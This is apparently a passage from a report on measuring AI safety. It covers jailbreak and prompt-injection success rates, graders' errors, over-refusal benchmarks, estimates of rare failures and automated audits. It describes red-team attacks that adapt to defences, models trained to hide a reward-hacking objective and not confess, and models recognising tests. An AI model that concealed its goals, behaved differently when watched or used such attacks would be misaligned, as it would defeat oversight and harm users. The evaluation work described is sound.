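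That part could be large. The grader flagged about 40 percent of the answers under attack. If its measured error rates held for those answers, the formula for flagged rates given earlier would put the true share of violating answers at about 19 percent. This estimate is rough, since the labelled items may not resemble the answers of the 39 systems. Goel and colleagues say the grader isn't accurate enough for a finished benchmark, though they consider its signal stable enough to assign grades.

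The score also depends on which attacks are in the collection. All but one of the attacks cut at least one system's score by more than 30 points, while the weakest had almost no effect overall. The benchmark counts them equally, so the weak attacks dilute the effect of the strong ones. Suppose the bank tries ten tricks, and one works half the time while the other nine never work. The average success rate is 5 percent, but a fraudster who knows the trick that works will succeed half the time. Goel and colleagues similarly say that the benchmark doesn't assess risk, because an attacker only needs to succeed once.

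They planned version 1.0 for early 2026. In June 2026, the MLCommons website still listed version 0.5 as the draft release, so these results are best read as a trial of the method.

### Attacks that adjust to the defence

Developers can train a system to recognise known attacks without making it any better at handling new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed that attacks tailored to a defence could defeat most of the published defences tested, many of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

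He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared fixed and adaptive attacks that use *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. They tested published defences on a small model, Qwen3 4B, using simulated office, travel and banking tasks. On average, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 percent of the time, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8 percent of the time. On another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 points higher for adaptive attacks than for fixed ones.

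The two averages aren't strictly comparable because He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but ran the adaptive ones, which need more resources, on a "vulnerable subset" of 40. Both fixed and adaptive attacks should succeed more often on cases selected for vulnerability.

Taking the best of several attacks also exaggerates success when there are few cases. Suppose six attacks each independently have a 35 percent chance of success on any case. The highest-scoring attack will appear to succeed about 45 percent of the time on 40 cases, compared with about 38 percent on 420 cases. Adaptation may therefore explain only part of the 20-point rise. Running both kinds of attack on the same 40 cases would give a clearer measure of its effect.

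Adaptive attacks can also change which defence looks better. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compared two ways of training a model to treat an attacked prompt like a clean one. Output training works on the text the model produces, and activation training works on its internal calculations. For the adaptive test, they trained a separate attacker model against each defended system. The table gives the attack success rates for GPT-OSS-20B, one of their five models.

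| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output training | 4.4% | 57.4% |
| Activation training | 29.6% | 37.0% |

Anyone choosing a defence from the fixed-attack results would have picked output training, which did much worse against the adaptive attacker. The two columns come from different tasks, which may explain some of the change. But activation training also did better against adaptive attackers on three of the other four models, although neither defence really worked on one of those three, Gemma 4.

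A low success rate for an adaptive attacker may only mean that the attacker was weak. In tests reported by He and colleagues, their own defence kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10 percent. This is good evidence that the defence resists those six, but an attack they didn't try might do better. Besides using positive controls, testers can bring in more attackers. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends public competitions to develop new attacks as a way to assess security under pressure.

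### Fixed attacks on leading models

Adaptive attacks are expensive because each one requires its own search against the live system. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, left them out when they compared leading models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. They assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 at random, and a red-teamer specified the other 500 from past experience, without tailoring them to any model, so both sets were fixed.

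The attacks carried harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then the promising ones on 24 others, and finally the remaining attacks on all 72. They called an attack a *universal jailbreak* if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in a domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks |
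| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

All four models have newer successors, but the difference between the columns will probably stay relevant longer than the scores, because it comes from how the attacks were chosen. The random and expert-guided attacks used the same building blocks on the same models, but the expert's combinations were 12 times as likely to break Grok 4.5 and 26 times as likely to break Gemini 3.1 Pro.

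None of the 1,000 random attacks was a universal jailbreak, but by the usual upper bound, as many as 0.3 percent of the possible attack combinations could still be one. There are over 100 million combinations, so if the sample represented them evenly, up to about 300,000 could still work.

The zeros are weaker evidence because the grader missed 23.6 percent of the successful attacks in a sample that people checked. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent and fall short of the threshold. In biology the grader missed a third of successes, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67 percent.

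The miss rate must vary between attacks, because an older model, Grok 4.3, yielded ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, finding none in biology for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cyber security would be, because the grader missed only 11.4 percent there.

Timm and colleagues turned their set of attacks into a minimum standard for safeguards. A system that fails it is open to attacks that other developers already block. Even a system that passes may not be secure, particularly since the advantage of adaptive attacks over fixed ones tends to be largest on the most robust models. In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It also estimates that finding a universal jailbreak in either of the two strongest models, if one exists, would cost an attacker over $14,000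 with the same search method, though another method might be cheaper.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a public tracker of AI risks in December 2026. One of its measures is how often prompt injection succeeds against a model within 15 attacks. iAfrica reports rates from 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the 15 attacks are all different, which is usually a harder test than repeating one attack 15 times.

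The result depends on the budget of 15 attempts. The same model would look much safer if the attacker had only one attempt, and much less safe with 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older model at three budgets. The last column shows what would happen if every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success.

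| Attempts | Measured success rate | If attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The shortfall at 100 attempts probably occurs because some targets are much harder than others. Attacks succeed against the easy targets early, and most later attempts fail against the hard ones. An auditor therefore can't calculate the rate at 100 attempts from the rate at 15, and has to test with the same number of attempts as the claim specifies.

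Some testers measure the budget in time instead. Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* describes testing at the UK AI Security Institute in which testers eventually broke every system, but the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. A success rate with no limit on effort would not have shown this improvement, because it was 100 percent for every system.

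At the bank, the number of attempts a test should allow depends on the defences around the assistant. If the bank locks an account after five suspicious messages, a test that allows 100 attempts from one account exaggerates the danger. But a fraudster with 20 stolen accounts can still make 100 attempts, five from each.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Developers often publish figures that look comparable but aren't. VentureBeat discusses a robustness score of 0.963 for one system and an attack success rate of 31.5 percent for another, Anthropic's browser agent before its safeguards engaged. The robustness score comes from known attacks on one type of task, while the attack success rate comes from an adaptive attacker in 129 browser environments. Subtracting 0.963 from 1 therefore doesn't give a 3.7 percent attack success rate that can be compared with the 31.5 percent.

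Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such mismatches undermine many published comparisons. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test estimates its own probability accurately.

In one example, researchers reported success rates of 89 percent for a new attack method and 31 percent for an older one, both against Llama 2 13B. They generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and picked the one that looked most harmful, but generated only one response per request with the older method. With 392 responses, even a 1 percent chance of success per response gives a 98 percent chance of at least one success, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

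Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B plain requests, with no attack method, 50 times each. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88 percent for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, with about 50 attempts each. The two studies used different graders, so this comparison is rough as well, but much of that method's apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of attempts.

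An attack set may include requests that a system can acceptably answer. One study used ten requests about political activities that supposedly broke OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would be clearly acceptable in two. A high "attack success rate" on such requests can mean that the system is answering reasonable questions appropriately.

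The grader can also create a difference between two equally safe systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks really succeed half the time against both, and the grader is right about 80 percent of the answers from each:

| System | Successes the grader catches | Failed attacks it wrongly flags | Reported success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

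Checking the grader's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its errors separately for each system and attack method. Timm and colleagues did this by model. Their grader missed 24.7 percent of successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0 percent on Grok 4.3, which is close enough for a fair comparison. They couldn't calculate a miss rate for the Claude and GPT models in the check, the kind of model that received the zeros, because the labelled sample contained no successful attacks on them.

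Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend defining what the test should measure, making sure that both rates estimate the same thing, and checking that complying with each request would be a failure. For the bank's two suppliers, this means using the same list of forbidden outcomes, definition of success and number of attempts. An adaptive attacker will send each assistant different messages, but the bank can keep the attacker's starting knowledge, budget and method the same.

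### Harmless counterparts

An assistant that refuses every request would be useless, but it would have a perfect AILuminate score, no resilience gap and no universal jailbreaks. A test made only of harmful cases can't distinguish this assistant from one that recognises attacks, so an auditor also needs harmless cases that resemble the harmful ones.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 500 expert-written adversarial requests about national security and public safety, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Each model gets a risk score for its answers to the adversarial requests and an over-refusal score for its answers to the harmless ones. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

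| Model | Risk | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |

These models are old, but the comparison is still useful because the two scores rank them in exactly opposite orders. Claude looks like the obvious choice on risk alone. But o1 might be better for many uses, since it refuses about a quarter as many harmless requests, though its risk score is 7.6 points higher. The choice depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

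The harmless cases have to be similar to the harmful ones. If the bank pairs "tell me my neighbour's balance" with a question about opening hours, an assistant that blocks every message containing the word "balance" will pass both. A better counterpart is a customer's request for the balance of an account they share with their partner. Like the contrast sets described earlier, this pair shows whether the assistant responds to the relevant difference, which is the customer's right to see the balance.

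To estimate how often customers would encounter such refusals, the bank has to multiply the refusal rate on these cases by the share of similar messages in real traffic. If 1 percent of the bank's messages resemble the harmless counterparts and the assistant refuses 21.8 percent of those, it turns away about 2,200 legitimate requests per million messages.

An agent that refuses an injected instruction should still complete the user's original task. He and colleagues therefore measure how often the agent finishes that task, both under attack and without one. An agent that stops working whenever it sees a suspicious email has a low attack success rate, but anyone who can email it can stop it from working.

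Shah and colleagues found this trade-off in Phi-4-reasoning. It was their only model on which output training resisted the adaptive attacker better than activation training did, but the model also became much less accurate on clean tasks. Settings that preserved its accuracy weakened the defence.

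## Controlled experiments: estimating the rate of rare failures from few samples

Suppose one response in 10,000 from the bank's assistant reveals another customer's payments. A random test of 1,000 conversations would probably find no leak. A skilled attacker might find one in an afternoon, but the bank still wouldn't know whether customers will see such leaks every day or once a decade.

Plain random sampling can measure the rate if the bank can do enough runs. If a failure has probability *p*, then *n* runs produce about *np* failures, and chance typically moves that count by about √(*np*), so the relative error is about 1/√(*np*). Getting the error down to 10 percent takes about 100 failures, which means a million runs when *p* is 1 in 10,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of runs needed for a one-in-a-billion failure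 at about 100 billion.

Several recent methods try to estimate the rate of rare failures from hundreds or thousands of runs. Some make failures more common in a controlled way, then use the results to calculate the original system's failure rate. Others extrapolate from the worst cases observed.

### Rates over outputs and rates over inputs

The same message can get a safe answer 9,999 times and cause a leak once. The chance of failure on one fixed input is a *rate over outputs*, written *f*(*x*) in the earlier formula for the failure rate. A *rate over inputs* is the share of messages in a stated mix that make the system fail. The overall failure rate for customers, *R*(*D*), combines the two.

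Two assistants can have the same overall leak rate of 1 in 10,000 for different reasons. Assistant A leaks with probability 1 in 10,000 whatever the message. Assistant B leaks every time it receives one particular kind of message, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the total, and never otherwise. A fraudster who sends A the same ordinary message 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one leak. The same approach would almost certainly get nothing from B, but anyone who discovers the right kind of message can use it repeatedly and pass it on. The bank could fix B by blocking those messages, which wouldn't work for A.

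### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws cases from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each result by how likely it was under the original distribution. The bank applied a simple version to inputs when it tested equal numbers of three kinds of conversation and weighted the results by each kind's share of real use. Most of the new methods apply it to outputs, by altering the model so that it misbehaves more often.

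Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the original model gives response *y*, and *q*(*y*) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let *h*(*y*) be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if not. After *n* responses from the altered model, the estimated failure rate of the original is

(1/*n*) Σ [*p*(*yᵢ*) / *q*(*yᵢ*)] · *h*(*yᵢ*).

This is correct on average, provided that the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

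For example, suppose a message can produce only two leaks, each with one exact wording. The table shows how often the original assistant and two altered versions give each leak.

| Leak | Original | Even version | Weight | Lopsided version | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another customer's balance | 2 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| Another customer's payments | 8 in 100,000 | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.01% | 0.8 |

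Out of 500 responses from the even version, about 250 are leaks. Each has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the true rate.

The lopsided version also leaks about 250 times, but in 95 percent of tests none of those leaks concerns payments. The estimate is then about 250 × 0.00004 / 500 = 0.00002, five times too low. In the other 5 percent of tests, at least one payment leak appears, and its weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to 0.0016 or more, at least 16 times too high. The estimates average out to the right answer over many tests, although each one is far from it.

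Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If a share *r* of the altered model's responses are failures, then

relative standard error = √{[(1 − *r*) + χ²] / (*r* · *n*)},

where χ² measures how unevenly the alteration has amplified the different failures. It is zero for the even version and about 3,200 for the lopsided one. With 500 responses, the relative standard error is about 4.5 percent for the even version and 358 percent for the lopsided one. Plain sampling would have an error of 447 percent, so making half of all responses fail has gained almost nothing.

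The bank might not notice the problem. Testers often check importance sampling by calculating an effective sample size, which falls when a few weights dominate. The lopsided version usually gives every leak the same weight, so the result of this check looks perfect. Yang and colleagues warn that testers can't use observed weights to certify that the altered model covers failures nobody has seen.

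### Harmful responses at a rate of 1 in 10,000

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applied importance sampling to five small open-weight models. The researchers first showed how much a test can miss if it uses only one response. They sent each model 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak and compared one response, built from the likeliest word at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

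| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the flagged responses may be the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags 1 response in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm in 63 percent of such batches. But if false alarms were that common for every model, Olmo couldn't have scored as low as 17.9 percent. So false alarms don't explain most of the Llama results unless the grader is much worse at judging Llama's responses.

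The researchers altered the models by *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activations as it writes, to estimate the rate for each request. They compared activations on harmful and harmless requests, found a direction associated with refusing, and partly removed it. To keep the altered model close to the original, they could blend the two models' word probabilities or let the original take over after the first few words. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

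The researchers report that this method can estimate harmful-output probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and that it matches plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Most of its estimates were close to reference values obtained from 10,000 plain samples per request.

This check is weakest at the rarest rates. A request with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 produces one harmful response in 10,000 samples on average. If the researchers saw exactly one, the 95 percent interval for the true rate would run from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. At this rate, plain sampling would find no harmful responses 37 percent of the time. The researchers left out requests where this happened, so the remaining references are too high on average. The evidence is much better for rates around 1 in 100, where each reference is based on about 100 harmful responses.

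Each estimate also applies to only one exact prompt. When the researchers had another model reword each request 25 times, with no adversarial intent, the probability of a harmful response often changed by orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19 percent for the worst rewording. If users sent all 26 versions equally often, the overall rate would be at least 0.7 percent, thousands of times the rate for the original. An auditor who measures a single wording precisely could therefore badly misjudge how often users will encounter harmful responses.

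The researchers then used the estimates from 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the worst rate among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were good. However, they apparently split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could be in both groups, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

### Forecasts from the worst observed cases

A test of 1,000 messages probably won't include the worst message that a million customers will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how bad that message will be. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*, which is *f*(*x*) again. Their method has four steps:

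1. Draw a sample of queries from the mix expected in deployment, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the bank tests 1,000 messages. The tenth-worst leaks once in a million responses and the worst leaks once in 10,000, so the factor is 4/6, or two thirds:

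| Number of messages | Highest expected leak probability |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

None of the 1,000 messages would be likely to leak if the bank sent it once, but according to the forecast, there is a message outside this set that is much more likely to leak.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The team mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the tested model's word probabilities without generating thousands of responses. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

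The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when the team forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34 percent of cases. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low in 72 percent of cases, so typical queries do not predict the worst ones well.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can change its slope substantially. In a smaller test that sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right in 75 percent of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

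The method can also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when users send each query once. These forecasts apply only to the mix of queries in the sample. Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same source and didn't study changes in the mix or attackers who adapt.

### What later methods need and how well they work

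Methods published later in 2026 need different kinds of access. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that needs a model's word probabilities from before and after safety training. The method calculates how the training changed those probabilities, then reverses the change and continues past the earlier version until failures are common. It measures the failure rate there and extrapolates back along a line. The same samples also give an importance-sampling estimate as a cross-check.

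They tested the method on 41 failure rates of Qwen3 8B models that wrote short pieces of code, such as a password check that could leak information through its running time. Of the 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to a few in 100,000. Each batch used 1,024 graded responses, plus some ungraded ones to decide where to measure.

Three of the harder cases show uneven amplification in real data. The estimates are multiples of the direct count, so a value of 1 is perfect.

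| Direct count | Extrapolation | Importance sampling | Original failures whose code also appeared in the amplified batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 39 in 10,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |

In the top row, importance sampling was about 77 times too low because the amplified model rarely wrote the failures that mattered. In the middle row, one rare failure with a large weight made the estimate 11 times too high. Extrapolation was closer in both cases but was five times too high in the bottom row. An auditor can't see the last column without doing the large direct count, so they can't be sure which estimate to trust. A large disagreement between the two estimates is still a useful warning.

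Yang and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, because it trains an altered version of the model to produce the failure while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. Their estimates are by far the best checked at very low rates, because they estimated how often a chosen word appears in a model's output, which they could also calculate very precisely from the word probabilities. For rates from 1 in 10 million down to 1 in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, but 5 percent of its estimates on GPT-2 were off by more than a factor of about 16. The models were also small, and it is much easier to define a word appearing, and to make it happen more often, than a harmful action by an agent.

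*Splitting* methods spend more effort on responses that seem likely to fail, without changing the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause many responses partway through and group similar ones by the model's internal activations. They copy responses in thinly populated groups and drop some from crowded ones. Copies share the original's weight, so if a partial response with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies, each gets 0.001. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the responses that fail. This estimate is right on average however the responses are grouped, but bad groups make it very noisy. With random groups, 91 percent of runs gave an estimate of zero.

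On a tiny story-writing model, 40 runs with one good grouping gave an average estimated failure rate of 1.29 in 100,000, compared with 1.24 in 100,000 from about a million plain samples. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plain samples contained only about 13 failures and the standard deviation of a single run was 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the rate itself. The method was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Its more distinctive advantage is that an auditor can reuse the responses after changing the definition of a failure. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition, the true rate was 28.9 in 100,000. Using the old responses, one version of their method estimated 28.5, while the importance-sampling method described above estimated 12.1.

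Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use splitting to estimate how often random inputs make a particular word the model's top choice. They search among internal activations instead of texts. They had reference rates from 4.3 billion random inputs, but only for models with up to four layers. Rival methods that searched for suitable inputs often returned zero for the rarest words, which an auditor could mistake for safety. Another rival tended to overestimate. Their own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from word to word, so an auditor who is particularly worried about underestimates might prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

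Only Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, can work from responses alone. They generate prompts by converting random numbers into strings of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). They keep the tenth of prompts that produce the most extreme responses, make variations that are at least as extreme, and repeat. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they estimated the chance of a response of at least 20,000 tokens. Three rounds of keeping the top tenth, followed by a final round in which 33.5 percent reached the limit, give

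0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335 percent.

This took 3,700 prompts. The estimates agreed with plain sampling in the four set-ups where the team compared them, but the team didn't validate estimates of much rarer rates. The prompts are nothing like customers' messages, and using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues say the results don't estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment.

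| Method | Access needed | Rate estimated | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | Weights and activations | Over outputs, for one prompt | 10,000 plain samples per prompt |
| Jones and colleagues | Word probabilities, or many responses per query | Over outputs, for the worst queries in a mix | Up to 90,000 further queries |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Word probabilities of two versions | Over outputs | Direct counts for 41 rates |
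| Yang and colleagues | Weights | Over outputs, for one prompt | Precise references down to 1 in a billion |
| Liu and colleagues | Activations | Over outputs, for one prompt | About a million plain samples on a tiny model, 10,000 on larger ones |
| Parulekar and Liu | Activations | Over random inputs | 4.3 billion inputs on very small models |
| Eshra and colleagues | Responses only | Over artificial inputs | Plain sampling in four set-ups |

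The bank can probably see only its assistant's responses, so it would have to ask the supplier to run most of these methods. It could choose the messages itself and ask for several wordings of each. It should also ask the supplier to test the method on a leak common enough to count directly, since a method that gets that rate wrong is unlikely to do better on a rarer one. The grader has to judge the output after the bank's own filters have been applied, or the estimate will be for the model alone and not the assistant. To estimate leaks per day, the bank also needs to know how often customers send such messages. Replayed traffic can help with this only for messages common enough to appear in it.

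## Controlled experiments: staged scenarios, and models that recognise a test

Some failures don't show up in the answer to any single message. Suppose the bank lets its assistant issue refunds, and the assistant pays one customer twice. Later, a supervisor asks it to summarise the day's refunds. An auditor can test whether the assistant reports the mistake by staging the whole episode with an invented customer, an invented supervisor and a payment system simulated in text.

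Staged scenarios let auditors study situations that are rare or too dangerous to try for real. However, the model may recognise that a scenario is staged and behave differently.

### From a short description to a scored conversation

Playing out such scenarios by hand is slow, so auditors increasingly have language models do it. Anthropic released Petri, a tool for this, in October 2025 and has used it on each of its new Claude models since Sonnet 4.5. When it released the third version, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders would trust that the results were neutral.

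According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's documentation, an audit involves three models and runs as follows:

1. The *auditor* model reads a *seed*, a short description of what to test. It invents a user and writes the background instructions for the *target*, the model under test.
2. The auditor sends the first message. Whenever the target calls a tool, the auditor writes a made-up result.
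3. The conversation continues for up to 30 turns by default. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A *judge* model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and cites the messages behind each score.

Petri includes over 170 seeds, but the average score across them doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could bring out the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

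A companion tool, Bloom, tests one behaviour in depth. In the latest version, presented in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the user describes the behaviour in plain language. A model then writes a set of seeds and a scoring guide, and Petri runs them.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested the original version of *Bloom* on ten models, each with hidden instructions that gave it a quirk. Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten from the same models without the instructions. The tenth model's quirk was self-promotion, which it displayed just as often without the instructions. The best judge's scores agreed well with human scores on 40 transcripts (a rank correlation of 0.86).

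The results depended heavily on which model played the user. One quirk made the target increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. With GPT-5 playing the user, the quirky and ordinary models differed by about 1 point on the ten-point scale, compared with about 6 points with other models in that role. An auditor who used only GPT-5 could easily have missed the quirk.

### Looking for planted flaws

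Hidden instructions are a crude way to plant a flaw. In a harder exercise in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective. With only four teams, the 95 percent interval for the detection rate runs from 19 to 99 percent, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise.

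Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from example conversations. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method on half of each group.

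The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The team ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

| Tools available besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
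| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri's standard seeds | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion drops the chat format and has the target continue raw text, while prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. These tools helped only when a second model generated a varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, it often ignored the tool, and it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Honesty steering, which alters the target's internal activations, did harm because targets often reported problems they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

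Petri's reports helped the investigator identify some behaviours but made it less likely to identify others. It identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the reports, compared with 17 without them. But it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the reports, compared with 60 without them. Investigators that read the reports asked about a third as many questions of their own. The standard seeds also cover a fairly narrow range of scenarios, mostly opportunities for high-stakes sabotage.

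Choosing the right scenario matters most when a flaw appears only under a specific condition. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary chat. When it had the target write the user's side of the conversation, the target wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models. Similarly, if the bank's assistant waived fees only for customers who mentioned a particular branch, testers would not see the flaw in any scenario that left out that branch.

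The success rate also depended heavily on how the team had planted the flaw. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3 percent for models trained on documents and given the weaker anti-confession training, and 22.2 percent for models trained on conversations and given the stronger kind. At a detection rate of 22.2 percent, a failed investigation lowers the odds of a flaw by at most 22 percent. That figure assumes no false alarms, which can't be checked on AuditBench because it has no clean models.

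A more capable investigator would probably do better than Haiku. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training leaves traces that may make planted flaws easier to find than accidental ones.

### How often models recognise a test

None of these detection rates would carry over to a model that behaves well because it has recognised the audit. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model's output mentions being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that such suspicion appeared in about 13 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI found that the rate for its o3 model on alignment tests rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during one stage of training,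 although that stage included no alignment training.

Counting how often models say they are being tested misses cases where they recognise a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of recognition inside six open-weight models, using a *probe*, a simple calculation on a model's internal activations, to distinguish test prompts from real users' messages. In every model, the best version of the probe ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real message over 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to a set of honesty tests contained no sign that the model recognised a test.

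The probe may partly have picked up other differences between the two sets of prompts, such as their topics. Its score for a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. However, pushing the activations in the test-like direction made models mention tests more often, so the direction has some influence on what they write.

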